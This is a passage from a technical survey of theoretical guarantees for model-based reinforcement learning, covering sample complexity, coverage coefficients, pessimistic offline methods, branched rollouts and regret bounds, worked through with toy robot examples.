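The identity for the planned policy contains V̂, which is estimated from the same samples as P̂. Hoeffding's inequality therefore does not apply, because it requires a function chosen before seeing the data. Agarwal and colleagues solve this by altering the learned model one state at a time. They make state s absorbing, with a constant reward that gives it the value u. For a fixed u, the values in the altered model do not depend on any sample from s, so the standard inequalities apply at s. The correct u depends on the data, but a grid of about 1/(1−γ)² fixed values contains one close enough to it, and the size of the grid enters the error bound only logarithmically.

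The other saving, a factor of 1/(1−γ), comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of V, which is up to 100 in the example, as if the next state could decide everything at every step. Bernstein's inequality uses the standard deviation of V(s′) instead. The variance of the total return satisfies its own Bellman equation:

variance from (s, a) = γ² · (variance of V(s′) + expected variance from s′ onward).

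The one-step variances, weighted by powers of γ², thus add up to the variance of the total return, which cannot exceed 100² = 10,000. Spread evenly over about 100 steps, this is a variance of 100 per step, or a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviations of 100 steps then add up to about 1,000, compared with 10,000 if each were 100. Because sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, this tenfold reduction means that the same accuracy needs only a hundredth as many samples. The variance can also be spread unevenly. When the robot jumps, everything that follows depends on the landing, and the variance of V(s′) is 21 at that step and zero afterwards.

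| What the proof bounds | Samples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 error at every pair | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹⁵ |
| Error in the optimal value, using the range of V | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹² |
| Loss of the planned policy, using the variance of V | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10¹⁰ |

The middle row covers only the estimate of the optimal value. Jamieson shows that using the standard argument to turn this estimate into a guarantee for the policy raises the horizon factor to 1/(1−γ)⁶. The total would then be 10¹⁶, which is more than the direct approach requires.

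No algorithm can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors when ε is at most 1. An earlier analysis of the same method by Azar and colleagues reached this rate only for ε below 1/√((1−γ)S), or 0.32 in the example. The first algorithm to achieve it for all ε up to 1 was model-free, which made planning in a learned model seem to need more samples than necessary. The new proof showed that the restriction on ε came from the earlier analysis rather than the method. It covers ε up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 here, and works with any planner, although a planning error of ε_plan inside the model can add up to 9ε_plan/(1−γ) to the error in the real environment.

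With much larger state spaces, the agent can plan well with fewer samples than the table has entries, even if the learned model is far from accurate in TV. For S = 100,000 and ε = 10, the theorem requires about 10,000 samples per pair. If the next state is equally likely to be any of the 100,000, each pair's sample misses at least 90% of them, so the TV error is at least 0.9. The policy's value is still within about 10 of the optimum. The guarantee assumes that the reward function is fixed before sampling, because someone who chose the rewards after inspecting P̂ could place them where the model is wrong.

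### One long run instead of independent samples

A robot that records its own experience does not produce independent samples, because each state depends on the one before, and a learning robot also chooses its actions based on earlier data.

The maximum likelihood proof needs only a small modification after this change. The next state is drawn from P regardless of the earlier history, so given the past, the expected square-root ratio is still 1 − H² at the pair just visited. The proof replaces the product of independent factors with an inequality for sequences of this kind, which *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses. Wang and colleagues obtain a total squared Hellinger error of order log(|𝒫|/δ) over all visited pairs, even if an adversary picks each action after seeing the entire history. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online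 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a related bound of 2 · log(|𝒫|/δ) on the summed squared TV. Dividing by n gives the same rate as before.

But the average is now over the pairs that the run visited. Under "always forward", the robot makes 2.5 moves on average before it reaches the dock, where it stays. In a run of 1,000 steps, the model's average TV error is therefore typically no more than about 0.0025, even if the model is completely wrong about cells 1 and 2.

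Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation of the Transition Density of Controlled Markov Chains*, find the same divide between error on visited pairs and error under a fixed distribution when states and actions are continuous. Their estimator is a histogram whose bins are chosen from the data. Its squared Hellinger error, averaged over visited pairs, is at most a constant times the smallest achievable sum of two terms: the error from treating the density as constant within each bin, and roughly the number of bins times log(n)/n. This bound requires no assumptions about how the actions were chosen. To bound the error under a fixed distribution, they need the process to keep returning to each region and to be mixing, which means that states far apart in time are nearly independent. *Estimation of the transition density of a Markov chain* (2012) had reported the same divide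 for chains without actions, under stricter assumptions. Histograms also scale badly with dimension. With a four-dimensional state and a one-dimensional action, the bins span nine dimensions (state, action and next state), so halving every bin's width multiplies the number of bins by 2⁹ = 512.

A transition model can sometimes be learned without mixing, and faster mixing can even make learning harder. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) considers the system x′ = a·x + noise, with |a| < 1 and a single recorded run. After a short initial period, the number of steps least squares needs to estimate a to within ε with probability at least 1−δ is roughly proportional to (1−a²)·log(1/δ)/ε². The effect of past states fades far more slowly when a = 0.99 than when a = 0.5, but least squares needs only about 1/38 as many steps. Disturbances build up in the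 slower system, so the state is large compared with the fresh noise and a is easier to estimate. For nonlinear systems, *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) proves error rates for learning from one run when the model class contains the true system.

### When the true model is outside the class

Without realizability, more data cannot bring the error to zero. Maximum likelihood finds the model closest to P in KL divergence, which can be far from the best in TV or Hellinger distance.

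*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, restated here for a robot that makes runs of H steps. One run in H takes place on ice, where the robot's wheels slip on every step. The other runs take place on an ordinary floor, where the wheels slip on half the steps. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and predicts a slip with probability σ(θ) on ice and σ(θ/√H) on the ordinary floor, where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ).

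With θ = 0, the model is exactly right on the ordinary floor and wrong only in one run out of H. But each icy run adds H badly predicted steps to the log loss, which offsets its rarity, so maximum likelihood gives θ = 1 even with unlimited data. For H = 100, this raises the predicted slip probability on the ordinary floor only from 0.5 to 0.525, but these small shifts add up over a whole run. The predicted distribution of complete runs has a TV error of about 0.2 however large H is, compared with about 1/H for θ = 0.

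In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can produce a model whose error, in squared Hellinger distance, exceeds the best available by a factor proportional to H, and that plain maximum likelihood can do arbitrarily badly. They study language models and imitation learning, but a transition model rolled out under a fixed policy generates sequences in the same way. The problem disappears if some model in the class is close to the truth in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that can be infinite when Hellinger distance is small.

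The ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant, but it requires a min-max optimisation over the whole class, which is impractical for large models. For a class of models with binary outcomes, Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from H to √H. They also prove that no efficient algorithm restricted to returning a model from the class can do better in general, under the standard assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the growth with H depends on how error is measured. Maximum likelihood does better when error is measured by KL over whole runs. In the icy-floor example, however, every θ has a KL of at least 0.31, so this measure does not show how good θ = 0 is.

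### Neural networks

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a finite class of 2^(32,000,000) networks. The natural logarithm of this number is about 22 million. With a million transitions, the maximum likelihood bound on average TV is then 6.7, which is vacuous because TV never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 4.4 billion transitions. The bound also assumes that one of the networks matches the environment exactly and that training finds the one with the highest likelihood.

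Other measures of class size look beyond the number of weights. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well the class can fit random noise on the given data. Several recent papers apply such measures to dynamics:

- Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, derive what they describe as the first bounds for continuous-time networks with general nonlinear dynamics.
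- *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) treats models that predict a compressed representation of the next observation. A larger representation loses less information but needs more data, and the bound on planning error grows in proportion to the number of planned steps.
- *LiND-JEPA* (2026) uses a one-step bound to compare two architectures and gives a condition under which splitting the dynamics into linear and nonlinear parts lowers the bound.

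These theorems help with design choices, but a smaller error bound does not prove a smaller error. Some results are further from practice. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) relies on the existence of a sufficiently accurate network, and *Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (2026) describes its bounds as existence results that ordinary training may not attain. There still seems to be no useful numerical bound computed from the weights of a large neural dynamics model.

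PAC-Bayes bounds come closer. The designer fixes a prior distribution over networks before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution, the posterior. For a loss between 0 and 1 and independent data, a standard version limits the gap between the posterior's expected loss and its training loss to

√((KL(posterior‖prior) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The penalty depends on how far training moved from the prior, not on how many networks the class contains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a prior that favours networks with short descriptions, so the penalty grows with the compressed size. If the million-weight network compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap with a million transitions is at most 0.06, compared with a bound of 3.3 without compression. The smaller bound covers only the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization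 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) criticises earlier bounds because many hold only for compressed or randomised versions of the networks people use.

The nearest success for a large next-step predictor is in language. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) combines compression with an argument that allows for dependence between successive words, and obtains informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Results for physical systems are more limited. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) handles a single time series with unbounded noise, but only for linear systems. In reinforcement learning, PAC-Bayes certificates such as those in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) apply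 to the policy, not to a model of the environment.

An error bound computed from held-out data does not depend on the size of the model class. For a loss between 0 and 1, the usual margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) holds however many weights the trained network has. Held-out log loss can also rank two models by their KL divergence from P, because the unavoidable noise cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

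With recorded runs, the margin depends on which loss the designer wants to estimate. If there are 100 independent runs of 1,000 steps each, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.004 for the average loss at the state-action pairs these runs visited, because all 100,000 transitions count towards the sample size. For the expected loss on a new run under the same policy, the margin is 0.14, because only the 100 runs are independent.

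## When the policy visits states the data did not cover

Maximum likelihood controls the model's average error on the data, but the simulation lemma uses its average error on the states and actions the new policy visits. Every theorem that relates these two averages has to assume something about the data, the environment or the policy.

### An action nobody tried

Suppose the robot stands at a fork and γ = 0.99. The fork gives a reward of 0.5. The left lane leads to a weak charger that gives 0.5 per step forever. The right lane leads to a strong charger that gives 1 per step forever in environment A, and to a ditch that gives nothing in environment B. Going left therefore has a discounted return of 50 in both environments, while going right has a discounted return of 99.5 in A and 0.5 in B.

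If every recorded run went left, A and B generate datasets with the same distribution. A method that learns only from these data must choose the right lane with the same probability p in both. It loses 49.5 × (1−p) on average in A and 49.5 × p in B. At least one of these losses is 24.75 or more, and recording more left turns does not change that. Realizability does not help, because a model class that contains both environments contains the true one, whichever it is. Only outside knowledge that rules out A or B can help.

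Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, turn this argument into a lower bound. Let ε be a limit on the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on state-action pairs missing from the data, and let rewards lie between −R and R. For γ of at least 0.95 and small enough ε, they construct an environment in which every method that learns from the data alone loses at least

R/(4(1−γ)²) · ε / log(1/(1−γ)).

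With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.002, the loss is at least 1.09, which is large for a policy that spends only 0.2% of its time on state-action pairs the data did not cover. A pair that the policy visits once, at the start, has an occupancy of only 0.01, yet it can determine every later reward.

### How coverage multiplies the error

Most datasets lie between full coverage and none. The coverage coefficient C of a policy π is, as before, the largest ratio of its occupancy d^π(s, a) to the data distribution ν(s, a). It is at least 1, because both distributions sum to 1, and it is infinite if π visits a pair that the data can never contain. To move the average error from the data to the policy, multiply and divide by ν:

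Σ d^π · TV = Σ (d^π/ν) · ν · TV ≤ C · ε_ν.

The simulation lemma then gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · C · ε_ν.

If γ = 0.99, so that returns lie between 0 and 100, and the average TV error on the data is 0.001, then the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900 and the predicted return is off by at most 9.9C. This bound is 9.9 when C = 1 and 198 when C = 20. No error can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once C exceeds about 10. A coefficient of 20 is not extreme, since it arises when a policy spends 20% of its time on an action that makes up 1% of the data.

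The factor C in the bound can reflect a real increase in error. The robot's jump has a coverage ratio of 10, so it adds 0.007 to the average TV error on the data but 0.07 under the jumping policy. With γ = 0.9, the horizon factor is 90, and 90 × 0.07 = 6.3, which is exactly how much the model overstates the return from jumping.

Poor coverage loosens the bound less when the guarantee limits the mean squared TV error, as likelihood guarantees do. The mean TV error under π is at most the square root of its mean square, and C multiplies the mean square inside the root, so the bound grows with √C rather than C. If the root mean square error on the data is 0.001 and C = 20, the bound falls from 198 to 9,900 × √20 × 0.001 ≈ 44.

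C treats all states as unrelated, so it is too strict for models that generalise. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) defines a coefficient that depends on the model class. For each candidate model, it divides the mean squared TV error under the policy by the mean squared TV error under the data, then takes the largest ratio. This coefficient never exceeds C. Suppose the robot's wheels slip equally often in every cell of a long track, and the designer knows this. A candidate that is wrong about cell 150 is then equally wrong about cell 50. If the data cover only cells 1 to 100 and the policy visits only cells 101 to 200, C is infinite, but Uehara and Sun's coefficient is 1. The guarantee then depends on the wheels slipping equally often everywhere, which data from the first 100 cells cannot confirm.

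Other kinds of structure help in a similar way. If transition probabilities are linear in a set of features, the data have to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses. If the state consists of components with separate dynamics, Uehara and Sun replace the ratio for the whole state with the largest ratio for a single component. With ten independent components that each have a ratio of 2, this reduces the coefficient from 1,024 to 2.

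### Planning for the worst model that fits

Ross and Bagnell's bound requires the data to cover both the comparison policy and the policy the planner picks. Nobody can check the second requirement before planning, and pessimism removes it.

Uehara and Sun first fit P̂ by maximum likelihood. They then keep every candidate model whose mean squared TV distance from P̂ on the recorded pairs is below a threshold of order log(|𝒫|/δ)/n. With high probability, the true model P is among them. Each policy π receives a score W(π), its lowest return over all the models kept, and the planner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest score. For any comparison policy π′,

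J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − W(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − W(π′).

The first inequality holds because P is one of the models kept, so W(π̂) cannot exceed the real return J(π̂). The second holds because no policy has a higher score than π̂. What remains is the error in evaluating π′ alone. The simulation lemma bounds it as before, and the result is

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c/(1−γ)² · √(C′ · log(|𝒫|/δ) / n),

where C′ is the class-based coefficient of π′ and c is an unspecified constant. The coverage of π̂ has disappeared. If the planner moves towards a region without data, some model in the set predicts a disaster there, and the score drops. The comparison policy can be any policy, even one that uses the whole history.

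In a variant of the method, Uehara and Sun keep the models whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Suppose the robot's dataset contains nine successes in ten forward commands in each of cells 1 and 2, and one jump, which landed. If we keep every model at least a twentieth as likely as the best fit, the lowest return for "always forward" is 7.35, which occurs when the success rate is about 0.67 in both cells. The jump's success rate can be as low as 0.05, so its lowest return is 0.45. Pessimism therefore ranks rolling forward above jumping, whereas certainty equivalence picks the jump and loses 5.01.

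At the fork, a pessimistic planner goes left because going right might end in the ditch. In environment A, it therefore loses 49.5 relative to the best policy. Choosing by coin flip would limit the expected loss to 24.75 in either environment, so pessimism does not minimise the worst-case expected loss. It guarantees only that the agent does about as well as the best policy the data cover.

The theorem's argument fails if P is outside the class, because W(π) may then exceed the real return. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, so a designer cannot use it to calculate the threshold. Searching over all policies and all plausible models at once is hard with neural networks. Uehara and Sun offer a simpler method that samples models from a Bayesian posterior, but its guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each environment.

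### Penalties in place of a worst case

Two methods from 2020 avoid the search over models by changing the rewards or transitions of a single learned model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty wherever the model may be wrong. Let u(s, a) be an upper bound on the model's TV error at each pair. For rewards between 0 and 1, the planner then optimises

r(s, a) − γ/(1−γ) · u(s, a)

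inside the learned model. The mirror image of the simulation identity, which uses the model's occupancy and the real value function, shows why this works. One wrong transition shifts the expected real value by at most u/(1−γ), so the penalty covers the largest harm the error can do. The penalised return of every policy is therefore a lower bound on its real return, and the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies

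J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · ū(π′)

for every π′, where ū(π′) is the average of u over the states and actions that π′ visits in the learned model. Again, only the comparison policy matters. A designer who really had a valid u could even compute this bound by simulation.

The penalty is severe for long horizons. At γ = 0.99, an error allowance of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, which is almost all of it. If the allowance averages 0.001 for the best policy, the bound on the loss is 19.8.

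MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, uses a hard boundary instead. It labels a pair "known" if someone can guarantee that the model's TV error there is at most α. All other pairs lead to an artificial state that pays the lowest reward forever. Besides terms for α, planning error and the starting state, the bound on the loss contains

2R/(1−γ) · E[γ^T],

where T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this term is 200 if that happens at once, 9.8 if it happens after 300 steps, and zero if it never happens. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy pass briefly through a doubtful region and return, whereas MOReL ends the simulated run. A newer method, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also ends the run in flagged regions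 but pays zero afterwards. That is pessimistic only if rewards cannot be negative. Otherwise a planner could gain by steering into the unknown to escape future losses.

### What an ensemble can miss

Both guarantees require an upper bound on the model's error at every state and action, including those without data. The fork example shows that such a bound cannot be learned from the data alone, because u for the right lane has to be large enough to allow for both A and B. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and tune the penalty's weight by hand. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and flag a state-action pair when the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a tuned threshold.

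Disagreement measures how far apart the networks' predictions are, but the networks can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose four networks learn from the robot's dataset, with its single successful jump. If each fits that jump, all four predict a safe landing. Their disagreement and predicted noise are both zero, but the TV error is 0.7. Different starting weights do not help, because all four networks learn from the same data, which contains no failed jumps.

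Another difficulty is that distances between predictions have the units of the state, such as metres or radians, while the theorem requires a probability. The scale of disagreement also depends on the task, so *UNIQ* (2026), a model-free offline method, calibrates it. However, calibration on data from the old policy cannot establish how large the errors are in regions that policy never reached. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests penalties outside the training data by correlating them with the actual prediction error on data that other policies collected. Correlation is useful for comparing penalties, but it does not show that a penalty is an upper bound on the error, since a penalty that always equals a hundredth of the true error correlates perfectly with it.

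Early experiments fit this picture. In tests on simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues found that the return in their pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. Yu and colleagues expected their method to do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, because u should be small on that data. But on one dataset of runs by a hopping robot, some of them by an expert, their method scored 23.7, while simply imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. This result shows that the guarantee for the ideal method need not hold for the practical one. The cause could have been an invalid uncertainty estimate or a failure of the optimiser.

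### Assumptions in a 2026 method

Recent work has changed the penalty more than the assumptions. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, penalise combinations of action and predicted next state that are rare in the data. They train a generative model to estimate the density of such combinations, and the penalty rises from 0 towards 1 as the density falls below a threshold. Their method, GORMPO, comes with a lower bound on the real return of every policy π. For rewards of size at most 1,

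J(π) ≥ J̃(π) − [ γ·ε_approx/(1−γ) + λ·ε_density + ε_reward ] / (1−γ),

where J̃ is the penalised return in the model and λ = γK/(1−γ) is the weight of the penalty. The constant K links rarity to model error: at every state and action, the L1 error of the model must be at most K times the expected penalty, plus ε_approx. The theorem also assumes that the estimated log density is within ε_density of the truth everywhere, and that the learned reward is within ε_reward of the truth everywhere.

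Each of these is a claim about all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, an error of 0.01 in the log density lowers the guaranteed return by 99. Where the true data density is zero, its log is minus infinity, so any estimator that assigns a positive density there violates the assumption. In practice this error may matter little, because the bounded penalty is already close to 1 for very small densities.

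Rarity is also an imperfect substitute for model error. If the threshold counts the robot's recorded jump as familiar, the predicted landing receives no penalty. ε_approx must then cover all of the model's L1 error of 1.4 for that action, which makes the bound useless.

Tumay and colleagues choose the penalty weight by running up to 100 episodes in the benchmark simulator, which an agent restricted to recorded data could not do. They also report that the best detector of unfamiliar data does not always produce the best policy. On a sparse hopping dataset, they added several density models to an existing offline method that scored 95.2 without them. The strongest detector raised the score to 95.5, while a diffusion model, a weak detector, raised it to 113.0. The average is over only three training runs, and the spread is large. They explain, plausibly, that the diffusion model kept the policy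 close to the data by giving almost everything a high penalty.

### When new data arrive after every update

An online agent can collect data with its new policy and fit the model again, so it has to trust the model only for the distance between one policy and the next. Janner and colleagues bound the return over such a step in their analysis of model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). Let π_D be the policy that collected the latest data. ε_m is the model's expected TV error under π_D, at the worst time step, and ε_π is the largest TV distance in any state between the action probabilities of π and π_D. For rewards between 0 and 1,

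J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 2ε_π/(1−γ).

The published bound subtracts twice as much, so it also holds for rewards between −1 and 1. The proof compares both J(π) and Ĵ(π) with J(π_D), the real return of π_D. J(π) and J(π_D) differ only in the policy, while J(π_D) and Ĵ(π) differ in both the policy and the model. The bound therefore counts the policy shift twice and the model error once.

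The bound needs no coverage coefficient, but it is useful only for tiny policy updates. With γ = 0.99 and ε_m = 0.001, the return may fall short of the prediction by up to 9.9 + 20,000·ε_π. This exceeds 100 once the action probabilities in some state change by more than about 0.0045. Changing a deterministic policy's action in a single state gives ε_π = 1.

### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO therefore uses the model only for a few steps at a time. It draws a state from the recorded data, simulates k steps of the new policy from there, and trains on the simulated transitions. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout. Its return differs from J(π) because the starting states come from the old policy and the last k steps come from the model. After collecting terms, their bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

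J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − [ γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ].

Longer rollouts reduce the influence of the old policy's states but increase that of the model's errors. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bracket by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises it by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is always larger, even when ε_m = 0. The bound is therefore best at k = 0, when the agent does not use the model at all.

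The cause is the term 2ε_π in the last part of the bracket. Knowing only the model's error under the old policy, the theorem has to assume that the error rises as fast as the change in policy permits. Janner and colleagues ran their fixed-model experiment to measure how fast it really rises. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy, the bracket becomes

γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ),

and an extra step is worthwhile as long as ε_m′ is below γᵏε_π. (Their main text defines ε_m′ with states from the old policy, but the proof in the appendix needs states from the new one.) The table uses γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.002 and ε_m = 0.0002, and supposes that a measurement gives ε_m′ = 0.0005.

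| Rollout length k | Possible shortfall, worst-case bound | Possible shortfall, with measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| 50 | 33.5 | 14.6 |
| 138 | 63.4 | 11.9 |

The case for short rollouts therefore rests on a measurement, not on the worst-case theorem. If the error grows linearly with the policy shift, a single model step helps only when the slope is below 1 and ε_m is small enough. In the worst case, the slope is 2. No theorem guarantees that a slope measured for earlier policies holds for the next one, and checking it requires real data from the new policy. The formula also did not determine the rollout lengths used in the 2019 experiments, which ranged from 1 to 25 steps depending on the task. On the hopping robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

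A different bound on limited model use leads to the opposite advice. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) studies an agent that plans H steps ahead with the model and adds a learned estimate of the value after that. Although the paper describes a trade-off between model error and value error, its bound is best for the longest possible horizon if the planning error is fixed and V_max is 1/(1−γ). The model terms then add up to 2γε_m/(1−γ)² for every H, while the effect of an error in the value estimate shrinks as H grows. The bound favours long horizons because it assumes a TV error of at most ε_m in every state, so changing the policy cannot raise the model error above ε_m. Whether theory favours long or short use of a model depends mostly on the assumptions about states outside the data.

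### A guarantee that the return never falls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that a loop of this kind can improve the policy without ever making it worse. They need a function D(M, π) that bounds how much a model M overstates the return of π. The bound has to hold for all policies close to the current one and equal zero when M is the true model. To be of practical use, D must also be something the agent can estimate from runs of the current policy. In each round, the algorithm chooses a new policy and a new model together so as to maximise

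J_M(π) − D(M, π),

where J_M is the return in model M and π has to stay close to the current policy π_k. Let the result be π_{k+1} and M_{k+1}. Then

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J_{M_{k+1}}(π_{k+1}) − D(M_{k+1}, π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k).

The second inequality holds because the algorithm could have kept π_k and chosen the true model, and the objective for that pair equals J(π_k). The returns therefore never decrease, and Luo and colleagues show that they converge to the return of a local maximum.

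This short proof assumes that the model class contains the true model and that the algorithm finds the best combination of policy and model. Nobody can verify either assumption for neural networks. A suitable D is also hard to obtain. One proposed version of D is the sum of two terms. The first is the average error in predicted value under the current policy, multiplied by γ/(1−γ). The second is the largest such error in any state, multiplied by (γ/(1−γ))² and by the permitted policy change. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted change of 0.01, the largest error has a weight of 98, and the agent cannot estimate a maximum over all states from samples.

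Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), the algorithm that Luo and colleagues tested, drops the limit on policy change. It also fits the model to the data separately from the policy, because they found that choosing the two jointly could make training unstable. SLBO performed well on simulated robots in 2018, but the monotone-improvement theorem does not apply to it.

### Separating the old policy's error from the new one's

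Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the part of the error that an agent can check before an update from the part it cannot:

J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k) ≥ Ĵ(π_{k+1}) − Ĵ(π_k) − |J(π_{k+1}) − Ĵ(π_{k+1})| − |J(π_k) − Ĵ(π_k)|.

The last term is the on-policy model error, which applies to the policy that has just collected data. The agent can estimate this error by comparing predicted and observed returns. The second-to-last term is the off-policy model error, which applies to a policy that has not yet run.

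Fröhlich and colleagues remove most of the on-policy error by using the model only to predict changes from recorded outcomes. Suppose a command of 1.0 moved the robot 0.90 metres, but the model predicts 1.00 for that command and 1.10 for a new command of 1.1. The corrected prediction for the new command adds the predicted change of 0.10 to the recorded 0.90, giving 1.00. If the real distance is proportional to the command, the true value is 0.99. When the agent repeats its old actions from the same states, the correction reproduces the recorded run exactly, whatever the model predicts. The on-policy error vanishes only with infinitely many recorded runs, and Fröhlich and colleagues assume that the model generalises to new actions.

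For the robot that rolls forward and could jump, removing the on-policy error of 0.21 raises the predicted advantage of the jump from 1.08 to 1.29 but leaves the off-policy error of 6.3 unchanged.

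## Guarantees for agents that collect their own data

A robot that is free to experiment can measure its model's error on a jump by trying it. Failed attempts reduce its reward, so theorems for agents that collect their own data bound the total reward lost during learning.

Suppose the agent acts for K episodes of H steps, always from the same starting state, and runs policy π_k in episode k. Its regret is

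Regret(K) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K,

where J is now the expected undiscounted reward of one episode. An agent that never improves has a regret proportional to K. If the regret grows only like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, and a policy drawn at random from the K policies has that loss on average.

### Acting on the most favourable model

An optimistic agent keeps every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it chooses the policy and retained model that together give the highest predicted return, out of all possible pairs. It then runs that policy and adds the new transitions to its data.

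At the fork with the unexplored right lane, a pessimistic planner goes left, but an optimistic agent goes right because the strong charger may be there. If it is, the agent has found the best policy. If the lane ends in a ditch, the agent loses 49.5 in discounted return once, and it then knows from the data that there is no charger. Its total regret never exceeds 49.5, whereas the pessimist loses 49.5 in every episode if the charger exists. The optimist needs someone to lift it out of the ditch before the next episode. A regret bound limits the total loss from such accidents but does not prevent them.

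### Why prediction errors bound the regret

Let P_k be the model chosen in episode k, and let Ĵ_k be the return in that model. If the true model is among those the agent has kept, then Ĵ_k(π_k) ≥ J(π*), because the agent could have chosen the true model together with π*. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ Ĵ_k(π_k) − J(π_k).

Under optimism, the bound depends on the error in evaluating the policy that the agent is about to run, and no longer involves the unknown best policy. Under pessimism, the bound depends on the evaluation error of the comparison policy instead.

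The simulation identity expresses the right-hand side through one-step errors. Summed over all episodes, this gives

Regret(K) ≤ Σ_k Σ_h E[(P_k − P)V̂_k] ≤ V_max · Σ_k Σ_h E[TV(P, P_k)],

where the expectations run over the states and actions that π_k visits in the real environment at step h. The agent can lose a lot only by visiting states where its model is wrong, and it records what happens there. In each episode it therefore either earns nearly the best return or collects evidence against its model.

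*Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) applies this argument to the recorded episodes instead of expectations. The regret then has three parts: randomness in the rewards, randomness in the next states, and the model's one-step errors. The first two have mean zero, and with high probability the randomness in the rewards contributes at most order H√K.

The likelihood guarantee limits the total error of P_k on the pairs visited before episode k. But the regret depends on the error in episode k itself, which can be large even when the error on past data is small.

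### A lock with a billion codes

In one example, a lock opens for a single sequence of H binary digits. In each episode the agent enters H digits and earns 1 if the lock opens. The state is the sequence entered so far. There are 2^H candidate models, one for each code, and they differ only in which final entry opens the lock. For H = 30 there are 1.07 billion models, but the natural logarithm of the count is only 20.8. By the maximum likelihood theorem, 2,400 independent transitions are therefore enough to bring the average squared Hellinger error on the data distribution below 0.01 with 95% confidence.

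Finding the code takes far longer. Each failed attempt rules out only one code. An agent that never repeats an attempt needs 537 million episodes on average, and no strategy is faster if every code is equally likely. The likelihood theorem still holds. After a million failures, every remaining candidate model predicts all the recorded data perfectly. The optimistic agent chooses one of these models and enters its code, but the model is almost always wrong about the one final entry that is new.

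Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove a general lower bound of this kind in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*. They construct a class of A^(H−1) models that contains the true one, where A is the number of actions. For any algorithm that uses fewer than about A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, there is some environment in the family where it has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy more than ε below the best.

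The lock becomes easy to open if the agent can see a light that goes out at the first wrong digit. The class still contains all 2^30 codes, but each failure now reveals one digit, so the agent opens the lock by the 31st episode.

### Measures that tell the two locks apart

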